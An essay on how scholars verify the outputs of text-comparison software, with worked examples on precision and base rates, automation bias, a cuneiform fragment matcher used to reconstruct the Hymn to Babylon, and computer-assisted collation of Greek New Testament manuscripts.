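# Human verification of AI outputs in humanities scholarship: when automated comparison speeds up research and when it misleads

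## How scholars compare texts, and what checking a machine's result involves

Philologists, textual critics and historians work largely by comparison. They set copies of a text side by side to recover what its author wrote, look for wording that one writer took from another, and match names across registers. Programs now do much of this comparing, and many also propose conclusions, for example that two scraps of parchment come from one book or that a certain playwright wrote a certain scene. Human verification means that a qualified person checks such a conclusion before anyone uses it as evidence. This check can be quick or very slow, depending a good deal on the state of the texts and on what editors ordinarily do with them.

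### How old texts survive

Manuscripts in an ancient or medieval author's own hand are rare. Mostly we have copies of copies. Scholars call any copy of a text a witness to it, whether the copy is a manuscript, tablet, inscription or early print.

Copyists made recognisable mistakes, such as writing a word twice, or skipping from one word to a similar one further on and leaving out everything in between. In Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), a collective volume on working out which manuscript descends from which, Marina Buzzoni describes a loss of this kind in the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle. All the surviving Old English manuscripts lack a sentence in the entry for 885. Scholars know about it because Æthelweard, who drew on the Chronicle for a Latin history, used a copy that still had the sentence. Other copyists corrected errors they noticed, sometimes wrongly, and some worked from two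 manuscripts and mixed their readings.

Fire, water, insects and rodents also destroyed pages, and binders cut up old books to strengthen new ones, so the pieces of one manuscript may now be in several libraries. A gap where the writing is lost or illegible is a lacuna.

### What an editor does with them

An editor begins by transcribing the witnesses. Programs that read handwriting now often supply the first draft. Their developers usually score them by character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added characters divided by the length of the correct text. A rate of 2 per cent means an average of one mistake every fifty characters, or roughly one a line.

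The next step is collation, the word-by-word comparison of witnesses to record where they differ. Different readings at the same place are called variants. For instance, Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius survives in three main manuscripts. Where Claudius is about to throw dice from a rattling box, two of them have *missurus erat resonante* ("was about to throw from the rattling..."). The oldest has *missurus fratrae sonante*, which makes no sense. Paolo Chiesa, who uses this example in Roelli's handbook, concludes that the other two manuscripts cannot derive from the oldest, because they have the right words here.

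Choosing among variants is seldom so easy, and counting the manuscripts that support each one does not settle it. If three manuscripts all descend from a single lost copy, their agreement counts as the evidence of one manuscript, so a fourth with an independent line of descent carries as much weight as the three together. Age is not a reliable guide either, since a late manuscript may be a faithful copy of a very good early one.

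When every witness seems wrong, the editor may emend the text by correcting a reading believed to be corrupt. An emendation that no witness supports is called a conjecture. Where the writing is lost, the editor may propose a restoration for the gap, or lacuna. In both cases editors rely on parallels, which are passages in other texts similar enough to help restore, date or interpret the one under study. Many parallels come from text reuse, the repetition of earlier wording in a later text by quotation, paraphrase or copying.

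These steps depend on each other. To judge which of two variants is older, an editor needs to know the author's habits, but the editor learns those habits from the text whose variants are in doubt. Roelli saw this circularity as one reason the work is hard to program in full, and in 2020 he thought software was nowhere near able to turn scanned manuscripts into a critical edition. Software has improved a great deal since then, but it can't remove the circularity, which comes from the material itself.

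### Programs that count, programs that rank, programs that write

What a scholar can check depends on what the program puts on the screen.

Some programs count agreements and differences between texts. The standard example is collation software, whose steps Tara Andrews describes in Roelli's handbook. The program splits each transcription into units, usually words, and may normalise them, so that "forty-two" and "XLII" both become "42". It then aligns the units that seem to correspond and displays the result, usually as a table. The scholar examines the result and either corrects it or rejects it, changes the settings and runs the program again. Each reported difference points to a place in two transcriptions, so the scholar can check it. However, collation cannot recover anything removed earlier. If the transcriber modernised the spelling, for example, any variants that depended on spelling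 are lost.

Other programs score and rank candidates, which are matches, readings or corrections that a program proposes and nobody has yet checked. Given a broken cuneiform tablet, for example, such a program might list the other fragments most likely to carry the same text, best first. The scholar can check the top candidates against the original, but any below the point where the scholar stops reading go unexamined. Anyone can recompute the score if it is a plain count of shared signs, but if it comes from a trained neural network, nobody can see directly why the fourth candidate ranked above the fifth.

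A third group of programs generates new text. They may fill a gap in a text, summarise a document or, in the case of a chatbot, list variants on request. In 2023 the editor Beshero-Bondar gave ChatGPT passages from different versions of *Frankenstein* to collate. Cummings (2025) reports in *The Future Is Already Here* that every answer contained errors, and that the chatbot sometimes exaggerated trivial differences and more often missed significant ones. Cummings ran similar tests in April 2025 on witnesses of the medieval poem *Piers Plowman* and found the same kinds of problems. Neither gives an error rate, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones they used, so these tests are weak evidence of what a chatbot can do today.

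The difficulty of inspecting the output is more lasting. A chatbot's list of variants looks the same whether the program took a reading from the witness or made it up. A scholar can easily check the entries, but checking that nothing is missing means going through the witnesses from beginning to end, which is most of the labour of collating them by hand. Asking the chatbot to write a collation script instead partly avoids this problem, since a scholar can read the script, keep it and run it again. Cummings concludes that scholars should trust such output in proportion to their ability to have produced it themselves. That seems right to me as a rule for experts, though it is least useful to the people who most want help.

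### Why a good matcher can be mostly wrong

Researchers describe how well a matching program does by its precision, the share of its proposed candidates that are correct, and its recall, the share of all true cases that it finds. They measure both against a gold standard, a set of answers that experts have fixed in advance. A false match is a candidate that experts reject after examining it. People tend to forget a third number, the base rate, which is how common true cases are among everything the program processes.

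Suppose a library has 1,000 parchment fragments and wants to know which come from the same page. There are 499,500 possible pairs, of which 100 are true. Even a program that finds 95 per cent of the true pairs and wrongly flags only one false pair in a thousand would report 95 true pairs and about 499 false ones (a thousandth of 499,400). Its precision, the share of reported pairs that are true, would be 95 out of 594, or 16 per cent.

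In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of false pairs that the program wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tiny too. The same invented program gives very different results in different settings:

| Setting (invented) | True pairs | False pairs | True pairs found | False matches | Precision |
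|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, half true and half false | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 fragments | 100 | 499,400 | 95 | 499 | 16% |
| 2,000 fragments | 200 | 1,998,800 | 190 | 1,999 | 9% |

So a method with 99.9 per cent precision on a balanced test set can still produce a list of candidates that are mostly false matches. Doubling the collection makes this worse, because the number of pairs to compare roughly quadruples while the number of true pairs in this example only doubles.

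The program is still useful, because it has cut the scholar's reading from 499,500 pairs, which nobody would have read, to 594. But it would be a mistake to publish the 594 as discoveries. Real false matches are also harder to rule out than my arithmetic suggests, because they are not random. They cluster where texts share stock phrases, such as prayers and legal formulas, so they look plausible. Checking the candidates measures the program's precision but not its recall, because the five true pairs it missed are not on the list.

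### Three questions a check can ask

"An expert checked it" can mean several things, and it is worth separating three of them.

To find out whether a machine has reported a text accurately, a scholar opens an image or edition of the manuscript and checks whether the words appear at the place cited. This catches misread letters, wrong references and invented quotations, but the scholar must be able to read the script and the language.

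Two passages can share words and have little to do with each other. *Parallelomania* (Sandmel, 1962), a lecture to biblical scholars on their enthusiasm for parallels, gives an example. The Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria writes of "unwritten law" and the rabbis of "oral Torah", which sound like the same thing. But Philo means the law of nature, as Greek philosophers understood it, while the rabbis mean the authority of explanations and expansions of the Pentateuch. Anyone who compares only the excerpts will accept the match, because the difference is clear only from the surrounding pages.

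*Does the similarity support the conclusion drawn from it?* A real similarity may come from copying, common authorship or a common date, or from none of these. Philo and the rabbis, for example, both thought Noah less righteous than Abraham or Moses. The parallel is real, but Sandmel sees no need for either side to have borrowed it, because both were reading Genesis closely, and Genesis calls Noah righteous "in his generations". Even when one text clearly used another, we cannot tell from the parallel alone which came first.

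Textual critics have to judge which agreements between manuscripts are evidence of a common ancestor. In one line of the *Heliand*, a ninth-century Old Saxon poem on the life of Christ, two manuscripts lack the word for "master's", so that repentant sinners find comfort in their own kingdom instead of their Master's. The agreement is real, but it might mean either that both manuscripts descend from one faulty copy or that two scribes each dropped the word. Editors favor a common ancestor because the two manuscripts share many such errors; Buzzoni, in Roelli's handbook, cites a count of twenty-three. Shared correct readings, however numerous, would not have supported that conclusion, since any two careful copyists will have those in common. A program that only totals agreements counts these correct readings together with the shared errors that editors rely on.

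This is why the question of meaning needs knowledge that is not in the matched words:

- **Period.** A phrase that looks like one writer's signature may have been on everybody's lips at the time.
- **Genre.** Comedies resemble comedies. In one collection of early English plays, Brown and Egan found in *N-gram matching as a test for authorship, genre, and date-of-composition*, shared phrases picked out a play's genre 63 per cent of the time and its author only 47 per cent, though there are also fewer genres to choose from.
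- **Material.** One ninth-century manuscript, now divided between Paris and the Vatican, has a part with Christian poems and a part with Virgil. Format, ruling, script and decoration suggest that both belonged to the same enterprise, which a comparison of their wording would hardly have revealed.

### When the checker leans on the machine

All this assumes that the person checking examines the machine's result carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* summarises research that distinguishes two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow bad advice, and omission errors when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

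Most measurements of automation bias come from aviation and medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on computer alerts for prescribing drugs, in which correct alerts cut participants' errors by 58.8 per cent and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the system gave no alert for a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than people working without a system. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed the same bias in diagnosis, even when the model was wrong.

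These percentages should not be applied to manuscripts in general, because a philologist with a month to spend on one doubtful reading is in a different position from a participant in a prescribing experiment. But a philologist who has to check 594 candidates by Friday is in a similar one. Omission errors are harder to catch than commission errors because they leave no candidate for a colleague to look up and dispute. The missed pair goes unnoticed until somebody happens to open both of the boxes that hold it.

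## Matching broken cuneiform tablets

For most of Assyriology's history, scholars of ancient Mesopotamian texts found matching fragments by luck. One small piece lay in a museum drawer for over a hundred years before Theodore Kwasman published it in 1998 as the beginning of the *Epic of Gilgamesh*. In 2018 Enrique Jiménez started the Electronic Babylonian Library at LMU Munich, an online platform meant to make such finds more systematic. It holds a corpus of edited literary works and a much larger collection of fragments transliterated into Latin letters, the Fragmentarium. A matching program compares the fragments with the edited works.

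### Overlapping copies, unstable spelling

Babylonian scribes pressed wedge-shaped signs, called cuneiform, into clay tablets, which are very durable but can break. When part of a private letter was lost, that text was usually gone for good, because there was only one copy. Literary and scholarly works are easier to recover because scribes copied them many times and the copies broke in different places. One fragment may preserve the left half of twenty lines and a fragment of another tablet the right half, with a few signs from the middle of the lines on both. Those shared signs show that the two fragments carry the same text, so each can fill gaps in the other.

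Pieces of a single tablet that fit together form a join, while duplicates are pieces of different tablets with the same text. Comparing the shapes of broken edges can't identify duplicates, because the pieces were never attached to each other.

A single find can be important. Through the twentieth century, readers knew the opening of *Gilgamesh* with gaps in both of its first two lines, according to The Conversation. A fragment published in 2007 completed it: "He who saw the Deep, the foundation of the country". There may be many more such pieces, since excavators have recovered about 500,000 cuneiform tablets and scholars have not thoroughly studied or published about half of the texts, according to Archaeology's *Hymn to Babylon* (2026).

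Cuneiform had no fixed spelling, so searching for a phrase as it is spelled on one fragment misses overlaps with fragments that spell it differently. Simonjetz, Laasonen and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Cuneiform Literary Texts as Text Matching*, give four ways to write the Akkadian word *aparras*, "I will divide". A scribe could spell it by sound as *a-par-ra-as*, *a-pa-ar-ra-as* or *a-pa-ra-as*, or use a single sign, *kud*, that stands for the whole word.

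The reverse problem is that one sign can have several readings. The sign that Assyriologists call *ud* can also stand for *tam*, *tu*, *par* or *ḫiš*, and at least three other signs can stand for *tu*. Scribes also left no spaces between words. On a well-preserved tablet the context usually settles the reading, but fragments in the Fragmentarium average only 111 signs and some are as small as a fingernail. An Assyriologist often needs to know which work a fragment comes from to read it properly, but has to read it to identify the work.

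### From signs to a score

The matcher gets round part of this problem by ignoring how the signs sound. It works in five steps.

1. The program replaces each syllable in a transliteration with the number of its sign in a standard list. If one scholar typed *tam* and another typed *par* for the same sign, both become the same number, so a disagreement about the reading no longer hides a match.
2. It cuts the sequence of signs into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of *n* signs. The four signs A B C D contain four runs of one sign, three of two (AB, BC, CD) and two of three (ABC, BCD).
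3. For each chapter in the corpus (a long work may fill several) it pools the n-grams of all known manuscripts into one set and counts each n-gram once. A fragment that overlaps a little with one manuscript and a little with another therefore gets credit for both.
4. It compares the fragment's set, *F*, with the chapter's set, *C*, by the overlap coefficient, |*F* ∩ *C*| / min(|*F*|, |*C*|). This is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the size of the smaller set.
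5. It ranks the results, and an expert reads from the top.

Suppose a fragment spells *aparras* as *a-par-ra-as*, the known text spells it *a-pa-ar-ra-as*, and the program uses runs of one and two signs. The fragment has four single signs and three pairs, or seven n-grams. The known text has five single signs and four pairs, or nine. They share the signs *a*, *ra* and *as* and the pair *ra-as*, so the overlap is 4 / min(7, 9) = 4/7, or about 0.57. A plain search would have found nothing. If the fragment had the single sign *kud* instead, the overlap would be zero, and a match would depend on the surrounding words.

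Simonjetz and colleagues also tried weighting the n-grams in two ways. The first weights each n-gram by the square of its length, because long runs are better evidence than short ones. A shared three-sign sequence then counts 9, compared with a total of 3 for three shared single signs. In the *aparras* example, the shared n-grams would count 3 + 4 = 7 and the fragment's full set 4 + 12 = 16, so the score falls to 0.44. The second gives more weight to rare n-grams. The corpus has 159 chapters, and an n-gram that occurs in *k* of them has the weight log(160 / (1 + *k*)), using the natural logarithm. The weight is about 4.4 for an n-gram that occurs in one chapter and zero for one that occurs in all of them.

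The matcher is a plain counting program, although press reports usually call the platform AI.

The choice of denominator gives high scores to fragments that repeat known lines. A fragment is nearly always smaller than its chapter, so its score is the share of its n-grams that scholars already know from other copies. A fragment that is half known and half new scores much lower, though an editor would much rather have it. A fragment that falls wholly inside a gap scores low too, because it shares only stray signs and common phrases with the known text.

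### The test on artificial fragments

To test the method on fragments of known origin, Simonjetz and colleagues picked 100 manuscripts at random from the corpus, cut out runs of 2 to 20 lines, and deleted signs along random break lines to imitate broken corners. After ten rounds, and after discarding empty pieces, they had 965 artificial fragments. They compared each one with every chapter, leaving out the manuscript it came from, and counted a success if the right chapter was among the three best matches.

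| Method | Right chapter in the top three | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signs, order ignored | 14% | a few seconds |
| Longest unbroken run in common | 90% | about 30 minutes |
| Sequence alignment, as for DNA | 79% | about 24 hours on a cloud supercomputer |
| N-grams of one to three signs | 88% | a few seconds |
| The same, with both weightings | 94% | a few minutes |

Picking three chapters blindly would succeed about 2 per cent of the time, so 94 per cent is a strong result. The paper calls the figure "Precision@3", but it is not precision in the usual sense, because even a successful list contains two wrong chapters. It is also not entirely clear what the figure measures, since the captions to the results describe it instead as the share of chapters that had a correct fragment among their top three. That would probably be an easier test, since each manuscript had supplied up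 to ten fragments.

The two slower methods help a human checker by showing which signs correspond, while n-gram comparison gives only a score. Simonjetz and colleagues suggest using n-grams to find candidates and the slower methods to display them.

They expected the matcher to do much worse on real fragments. Every artificial fragment belonged to a chapter in the corpus, but most real ones don't, and a program that always returns a best match will return a wrong one for those. Transliterations of real fragments also contain signs that scholars misread because the clay was damaged, and cutting up a clean transliteration doesn't reproduce these errors.

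### Three finds in three hundred

The same paper reports a more realistic trial. The team had just added a chapter of *Maqlû* ("Burning"), a work of rituals and incantations against witchcraft, and ran it against the whole collection of about 27,000 fragments. An expert inspected the 300 highest-ranked fragments and found three manuscripts of *Maqlû* that nobody had identified before.

Three new finds among 300 fragments is a precision of 1 per cent, or higher if the list also contained pieces that scholars already knew to be *Maqlû*. This is far below the 94 per cent, but the base rate was tiny. Without the ranking, the expert would have had to go through all 27,000 fragments to be sure of finding the same three. At an assumed five minutes each, reading 300 fragments takes 25 hours, or about three working days, while reading all 27,000 takes 2,250 hours, which is more than a working year.

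The trial leaves the recall unknown, because nobody read the other 26,700 fragments for *Maqlû*. This affects how good the ranking looks as well as how complete the harvest was. Suppose an expert had read 300 fragments taken at random:

| True new fragments in the collection (assumed) | Recall of the top 300 | Finds expected in a random 300 | Advantage of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.03 | 90 times |
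| 6 | 50% | 0.07 | 45 times |
| 30 | 10% | 0.33 | 9 times |

Even in the last row, the ranking is well worth having, but an editor who took the three finds as all the *Maqlû* in the collection would miss nine out of ten fragments. Researchers could narrow down the share missed with fairly little work by removing already identified *Maqlû* manuscripts from the chapter and counting how many come back in the top 300. The paper doesn't report such a test.

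A precision of 1 per cent is tolerable here because an expert can reject a wrong candidate in a few minutes, while a correct one stays in the edition permanently. The expert can also use evidence that the score leaves out. Copies of a Babylonian work generally break their lines at the same places, so the signs on a true fragment should fall in the right lines and at the right distance from each other. Checking this usually lets the expert quickly rule out a fragment that merely contains the same common sequences.

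### The Hymn to Babylon

The platform's best-known result is a hymn praising the god Marduk, his temple, the city of Babylon and its citizens. Fadhil and Jiménez published it in 2025 in *Literary Texts from the Sippar Library V*. They started from a large tablet in the Iraq Museum that excavators had found at Sippar, north of Babylon. After transliterating it, they looked for overlaps in the Fragmentarium.

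Published counts of the manuscripts differ. The edition's abstract gives 20, but the edition lists 21, made up of 31 fragments. Two of those fragments form the Sippar tablet, which leaves 29 fragments from 20 other tablets. LMU's announcement, *Hymn to Babylon discovered* (2025), gives "30 other manuscripts", which seems to count each fragment as a separate copy.

Before the platform existed, specialists had already connected parts of three of the 21 tablets. Irving Finkel joined four pieces of one of the Babylon tablets in 1984. In 1992 Andrew George recognised that a school tablet duplicated part of the same text, and in 2005 Benjamin Foster compared that school tablet with another from Assur, which editors had known since the 1920s. None of them had the long Sippar text to show what the whole was.

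Once the fragments had been brought together, Fadhil and Jiménez used ordinary philological methods. They dated the tablets by sign shapes and spelling habits. Two late copies share an odd word in line 121, *kurunnu* where the older ones have *gurrunu*, and the editors concluded that both go back to one earlier copy. Editors of medieval manuscripts use the same argument from shared errors.

The overlaps also changed how scholars understood passages they thought they could already read. One line on the Assur tablet describes the Babylonians sharing something out. One dictionary interpreted this as beer rations, and a 2023 edition as a share of the Babylonians' own silver. The Sippar tablet has a clearer spelling of the same line, in which the disputed word is probably "absent". The line would then mean that the Babylonians divide an inheritance fairly even with someone who is not there. Elsewhere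 on the Assur tablet, a re-examination in June 2024 showed that a sign earlier editors had read as *la* is *su*. The translation of that passage now mentions a herd instead of "of all Babylon".

Shared wording alone would sometimes have misled the editors. Line 39 of the hymn occurs word for word in another hymn to Marduk, so a scrap with only that line could belong to either. Lines 26 and 27, in which a god prepares to speak, are a formula found mainly in narrative poems, and a new fragment of *Gilgamesh* has nearly the same words. An editor needs the preceding or following lines to place such a piece.

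About two-thirds of the hymn's estimated 250 lines now survive in whole or in part. The edition shows about a hundred lines missing or badly damaged at the end, although the LMU announcement says the scholars completely deciphered the hymn. Fadhil and Jiménez list sixteen more fragments that might come from the lost sections but leave them out of the text. They also discuss a piece that probably belongs to one of the late tablets but doesn't overlap with any known line. The matcher can't help much with these because there is no second copy to compare them with. If one turns up, scholars may be able to place some of the sixteen quickly.

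### What "decades" means

Jiménez says in the LMU announcement that identifying the other manuscripts would formerly have taken decades. In *Enrique Jiménez*, an earlier podcast interview with Taylor, he said that finding the 26 fragments known at the time would once have taken something like 30 or 40 years of visits, mostly to the British Museum, but now took a couple of days from home.

This is an expert's estimate, and nobody timed the old method on the same task. It is plausible, since an Assyriologist could not have asked to see every unidentified fragment in London in the hope of finding one hymn. But the couple of days covers only the search, and somebody first had to read and transliterate the fragments. Several scholars gave the project notebooks that they had filled over decades of museum visits, and Fadhil and Jiménez name ten people whose transliterations were used to identify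 the manuscripts, among them the late W. G. Lambert. A good part of the decades of work had already gone into those notebooks, and the platform saves scholars from repeating it for each new text.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the matcher. Jiménez told Taylor that only expert users could run it at the time, and he credited the 26 finds to the Fragmentarium as a whole. Some may have come from the matcher's rankings and others from scholars' word searches.

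Counts of joins are somewhat better evidence, because they cover the whole project. The Conversation reports 5,000 joined pieces in the 150 years before the project and 1,500 in its first five, a rise from about 33 a year to 300. Archaeology quotes Jiménez as giving 6,000 for the earlier period, or 40 a year. The platform's own description, as reproduced by AWOL (2024), gives around 1,200 joins, or perhaps 240 a year if they also took five years. On any of these figures, the rate rose at least sixfold. But the earlier rate is an average going back to the nineteenth century, and the project also brought money, staff and thousands of new photographs, so the program can't be credited with the whole increase.

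### How a candidate gets into print

A match on the platform becomes a published claim when a named scholar argues for it. In Rozzi, Jiménez and Bennett's *From the Electronic Babylonian Literature Lab 48‑51* (2025), for example, each note has a single author and sets out the signs line by line, with brackets around restored text and question marks on doubtful readings. A translation and comments on the difficult words follow, with drawings of some tablets. The journal sent the article to reviewers and accepted it sixteen days after submission.

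One of the fragments, BM.46069 in the British Museum, fills a gap in Tablet VII of *Gilgamesh*, shortly before the dying Enkidu curses a great door that he and Gilgamesh had made for a temple in Nippur. In the new lines the two friends travel to Nippur, so Enkidu is standing in front of the door when he curses it, not imagining it in a feverish delusion. Jean Bottéro had guessed in 1992 that they made this journey, and he restored a line to match. Restorations are rarely checked against the missing text, but his was, and it turned out to be right.

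The same fragment's columns don't line up as Jiménez assumed in 2023, when he placed another, tiny piece of the tablet at the bottom of the first column. He now thinks the tiny piece may belong at the top of the second, though that would make the first column unusually short. The text on the piece is the same in either place, so a program that compares wording would not flag the first arrangement.

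Geraldina Rozzi discusses a piece of a tablet from Nippur that seems to tell part of the Babylonian flood story, with a god who cannot sleep and some stock phrases of epic. It may come from the same tablet as a flood fragment that scholars have known for over a century. That fragment shares few lines with other versions of the story, and the two pieces form the sign *ma* differently. Rozzi leaves the question open. She says the difference may cast doubt on the connection, but notes that scribes of the period sometimes varied their signs within a tablet.

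By 2025 the platform had more than 31,000 transliterated texts, and the speed of human readers has limited how quickly it can add more. The project announced in its February 2026 newsletter, carried in an updated copy by AWOL's *Open Access Journal* (2023), that the matcher could now also use texts that a program had read automatically from photographs. The matcher can therefore compare fragments that no Assyriologist has had time to transliterate, but these texts contain more misread signs. The newsletter does not include an error rate. If the program misread one sign in ten at random, about 81 per cent of two-sign sequences and 73 per cent of three-sign sequences would be correct, and the longer sequences count most in the weighted score. An expert checking a proposed match from one of these texts has to start by reading the photograph, because no one may have read that fragment before.

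## Comparing the manuscripts of the Greek New Testament

Editors of the New Testament have more than 5,500 Greek manuscripts to compare, whereas editors of Babylonian literature often have to search for a second copy of a line. The Greek manuscripts range from papyrus scraps of the second or third century to volumes copied in the nineteenth, and no two agree exactly. Editors have to work out which of the thousands of differences are old and which ones later copyists introduced.

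The main project of this kind is the *Editio Critica Maior* (ECM), a very large edition that began to appear in 1997. Its editors document the history of the Greek text over its first thousand years and reconstruct what they call the initial text, the wording from which all the surviving copies descend. The initial text may differ from what the author wrote, because copyists could have changed the text before the surviving lines of copies branched off. The Institute for New Testament Textual Research in Münster (INTF, its German initials) leads the work, with partners in Birmingham and Wuppertal. The editors' decisions reach ordinary readers because the standard one-volume Greek text, Nestle-Aland, adopts them, and many translators work from it.

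### Two transcribers and a third reader

For each book, the editors choose about 200 manuscripts to transcribe in full. They mostly leave out those that agree with the majority of manuscripts at more than 90 per cent of a set of test passages. Nearly identical copies would add little, but the selection limits what a program can find later. *An Analysis of the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method Using Phylogenetics* (Edmondson, 2018) compares the ECM of Jude, which uses 140 manuscripts, with Wasserman's edition, which uses all 560. The fuller edition added many new readings and further support for rare ones.

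*The Editio Critica Maior of the Greek New Testament* (Houghton, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reports that two people transcribe each manuscript independently. In Münster the transcribers are trained undergraduates, while the Birmingham project also uses volunteers and postdoctoral scholars. A program lists every difference between the two transcriptions, and a third person resolves each one by checking images of the manuscript.

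Comparing two independent transcriptions of the same manuscript takes little work and is effective, because an error goes unnoticed only if both transcribers make it in the same place. Suppose each transcriber makes 20 errors in 10,000 words, scattered at random. The chance that both get the same word wrong even once is only about 4 per cent (20 × 20 / 10,000).

Real errors are not scattered at random, since two people can easily stumble over the same faded line. The procedure also has a weak point of its own. Transcribers start from a file of a printed Greek text and alter it until it matches the manuscript, so anyone who overlooks a difference leaves the printed reading in place. If both overlook it, the files agree and the program reports nothing. Münster starts from Nestle-Aland, and Birmingham has used an older printed text that is closer to most manuscripts and needs fewer changes.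 Houghton and colleagues call this difference immaterial, because the finished file represents the manuscript either way. That holds if nobody overlooks anything. Giving the two transcribers different starting texts would expose some of the oversights they share. (Two drafts from the same handwriting-recognition program would be a poor check for a similar reason.)

### What the collation program leaves to the editor

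The editors then collate the finished transcriptions by computer. Normalising the words first helps the program match them, but it can hide a real variant. *Normalization*, a tutorial for the collation program CollateX, uses two witnesses, "Look, a koala!" and "Look, Koala!". If the program ignores capitals, it treats "koala" and "Koala" as the same word. Editors usually want this, but here the capital is a clue that the second speaker is talking *to* the koala.

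Greek manuscripts raise the same difficulty with vowels. Later copyists pronounced several vowels alike and often swapped them, usually without changing the meaning. But the words for "we" (*hēmeis*) and "you" (*hymeis*) differ by just such a vowel, so a rule that ignored every swap would treat two different statements as the same. ECM editors can replace a spelling at one place or throughout a book, but replacing it throughout is riskier. The edition marks citations where the editors have adjusted a manuscript's spelling. The software stores the replacements separately, so the editors can undo them and run the collation again, but someone must first suspect that a replacement has hidden a variant.

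The alignment also needs correcting by hand. Suppose one witness has "the father and the son" and another has only "the son":

| Witness | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the | father | and | the | son |
| B, one alignment | the | – | – | – | son |
| B, another alignment | – | – | – | the | son |

Each alignment has two matches and three gaps, so a program that counts matches can't choose between them. An editor can look at how other witnesses vary here and pick the alignment that makes their differences easiest to follow. The editor also decides whether the missing words are one variant or three, and whether to record a change of word order separately from changes in the words themselves. Houghton and colleagues say the software can track all these interventions, which are normally "extremely numerous".

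### Adding up thousands of small decisions

A simple family tree of manuscripts gives each copy one parent. This works badly for the New Testament because scribes often mixed readings from several sources, including their own memory of a familiar verse. Textual critics call this contamination. Each act of mixing probably changed little, as Mink explains in *The Coherence-Based Genealogical Method*, but it happened very many times, and most of the intermediate copies are lost. In almost any pair of surviving manuscripts, each now has the older reading in some places.

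Gerd Mink developed the Coherence-Based Genealogical Method (CBGM) at INTF to deal with this. Its users treat the text in a manuscript as the witness, apart from the parchment or paper that carries it, because a late manuscript can preserve a very old text. They also assume that scribes generally tried to copy faithfully and used few sources, which were closely related to each other. The work goes in a loop:

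1. The computer compares every pair of witnesses. It divides the number of places where they agree by the number of places of variation where both have text. In the seven short letters from James to Jude, known as the Catholic Letters, the average is 87.6 per cent.
2. At each place, the editors decide which reading arose from which and draw a small family tree of the readings, called a local stemma. They use ordinary philological arguments, such as which reading a copyist had more reason to change, and leave the hard places open at first.
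3. The computer adds up these decisions. If one witness has the earlier reading more often than the other, it counts as a potential ancestor of the other.
4. The editors go back to the local stemmata with these results, fill in some of the open places, revise others, and run the totals again.

Suppose witnesses W1 and W2 both have text at 3,000 places and agree at 2,760 of them, or 92 per cent. The editors might judge the other 240 as follows:

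| Editors' decision | Places |
|---|---|
| W1 has the earlier reading | 130 |
| W2 has the earlier reading | 70 |
| Undecided, or neither reading comes from the other | 40 |

W1 is then a potential ancestor of W2, with a lead of 60. If the editors reversed 31 of the decisions in W1's favour, about 1 per cent of the 3,000 places, the count would be 99 to 101 and W2 would become the potential ancestor. Had the count been 102 to 98, three reversals would have been enough. Edmondson criticises the method's standard diagrams for leaving out this margin, since an arrow based on a lead of 4 looks the same as one based on a lead of 60.

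Mink's reply to a critic, *Remarks on Carlson, "A Bias at the Heart of the CBGM"*, compares the text of Acts in two fourth-century manuscripts, Codex Vaticanus and Codex Sinaiticus. Vaticanus has the earlier reading at 328 places and Sinaiticus at 192. Vaticanus is therefore a potential ancestor of Sinaiticus, even though Sinaiticus has the earlier reading in more than a third of these places. The term "potential ancestor" does not imply that either manuscript was copied from the other.

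### "By this name" or "in this matter"

The First Letter of Peter tells people who suffer as Christians to glorify God, and the manuscripts differ on the next phrase (4:16). Earlier editions of Nestle-Aland printed "by this name", the reading in Vaticanus, Sinaiticus and an important early papyrus. The ECM prints "in this matter", although no surviving Greek manuscript with that reading is older than the ninth century.

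Edmondson reconstructs how the computer results bear on this choice. For each reading, a program links every witness to its closest potential ancestor with the same reading, searching only a set number of candidates, here ten. If the initial text had "matter", all the witnesses with "matter" form one connected group, so the reading needs to have arisen only once. The witnesses with "name" fall into four groups, which means that four copyists independently changed "matter" to "name". If the initial text had "name", somebody must have changed it to "matter", and later copyists must have changed it back at least three times.

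The evidence favours "matter" only narrowly. The diagrams imply four changes of wording if "matter" came first and five if "name" did (two in one direction and three in the other). The links also depend on the cut-off of ten potential ancestors. For manuscript 1735, the six closest potential ancestors all have "name" and the seventh has "matter", so a cut-off of six would add another independent change. An editor can't judge from rank alone how close a relative is. The first and seventh potential ancestors of 1735 differ by only 0.73 percentage points in their agreement with it, while the first and second for manuscript 1832 differ by nearly six.

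The editors also argued that "matter" is the harder reading, the one a copyist would be more likely to replace. Edmondson finds the diagrams hard to dispute but thinks there is a strong case that "name" is the harder one. He thinks "name" could still be original, since that would require only three copyists to have changed the word back, each at the head of a fairly small group. But the phrase "name of Christ" two verses earlier might well have prompted several copyists to write "name" here. The program cannot weigh either possibility.

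### How much the printed text changed

Changes of this kind are rare. The 2013 edition of the Catholic Letters applied the method to all seven letters together and, according to Edmondson, made a small number of changes to the text. Houghton and colleagues describe them as a direct result of the method and as the first changes to the Nestle-Aland text in almost two decades. The editors also had new transcriptions and fuller evidence, so it is hard to say how many of these changes they would have made without the method.

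One of a few striking changes is in Jude 5, which recalls the rescue of Israel from Egypt. Nestle-Aland previously had "the Lord" as the rescuer, and the ECM has "Jesus". Most of the earlier committee had found that reading so difficult as to be impossible, despite its good manuscript support.

Some specialists expected more changes. *The Critical Edition of the Greek OT and NT* (2020) quotes J. K. Elliott's complaint that the editors seemed to have taken the traditional text as their starting point and "only gently or reluctantly adapted it". They may have made few changes for that reason, or because earlier editors had mostly been right.

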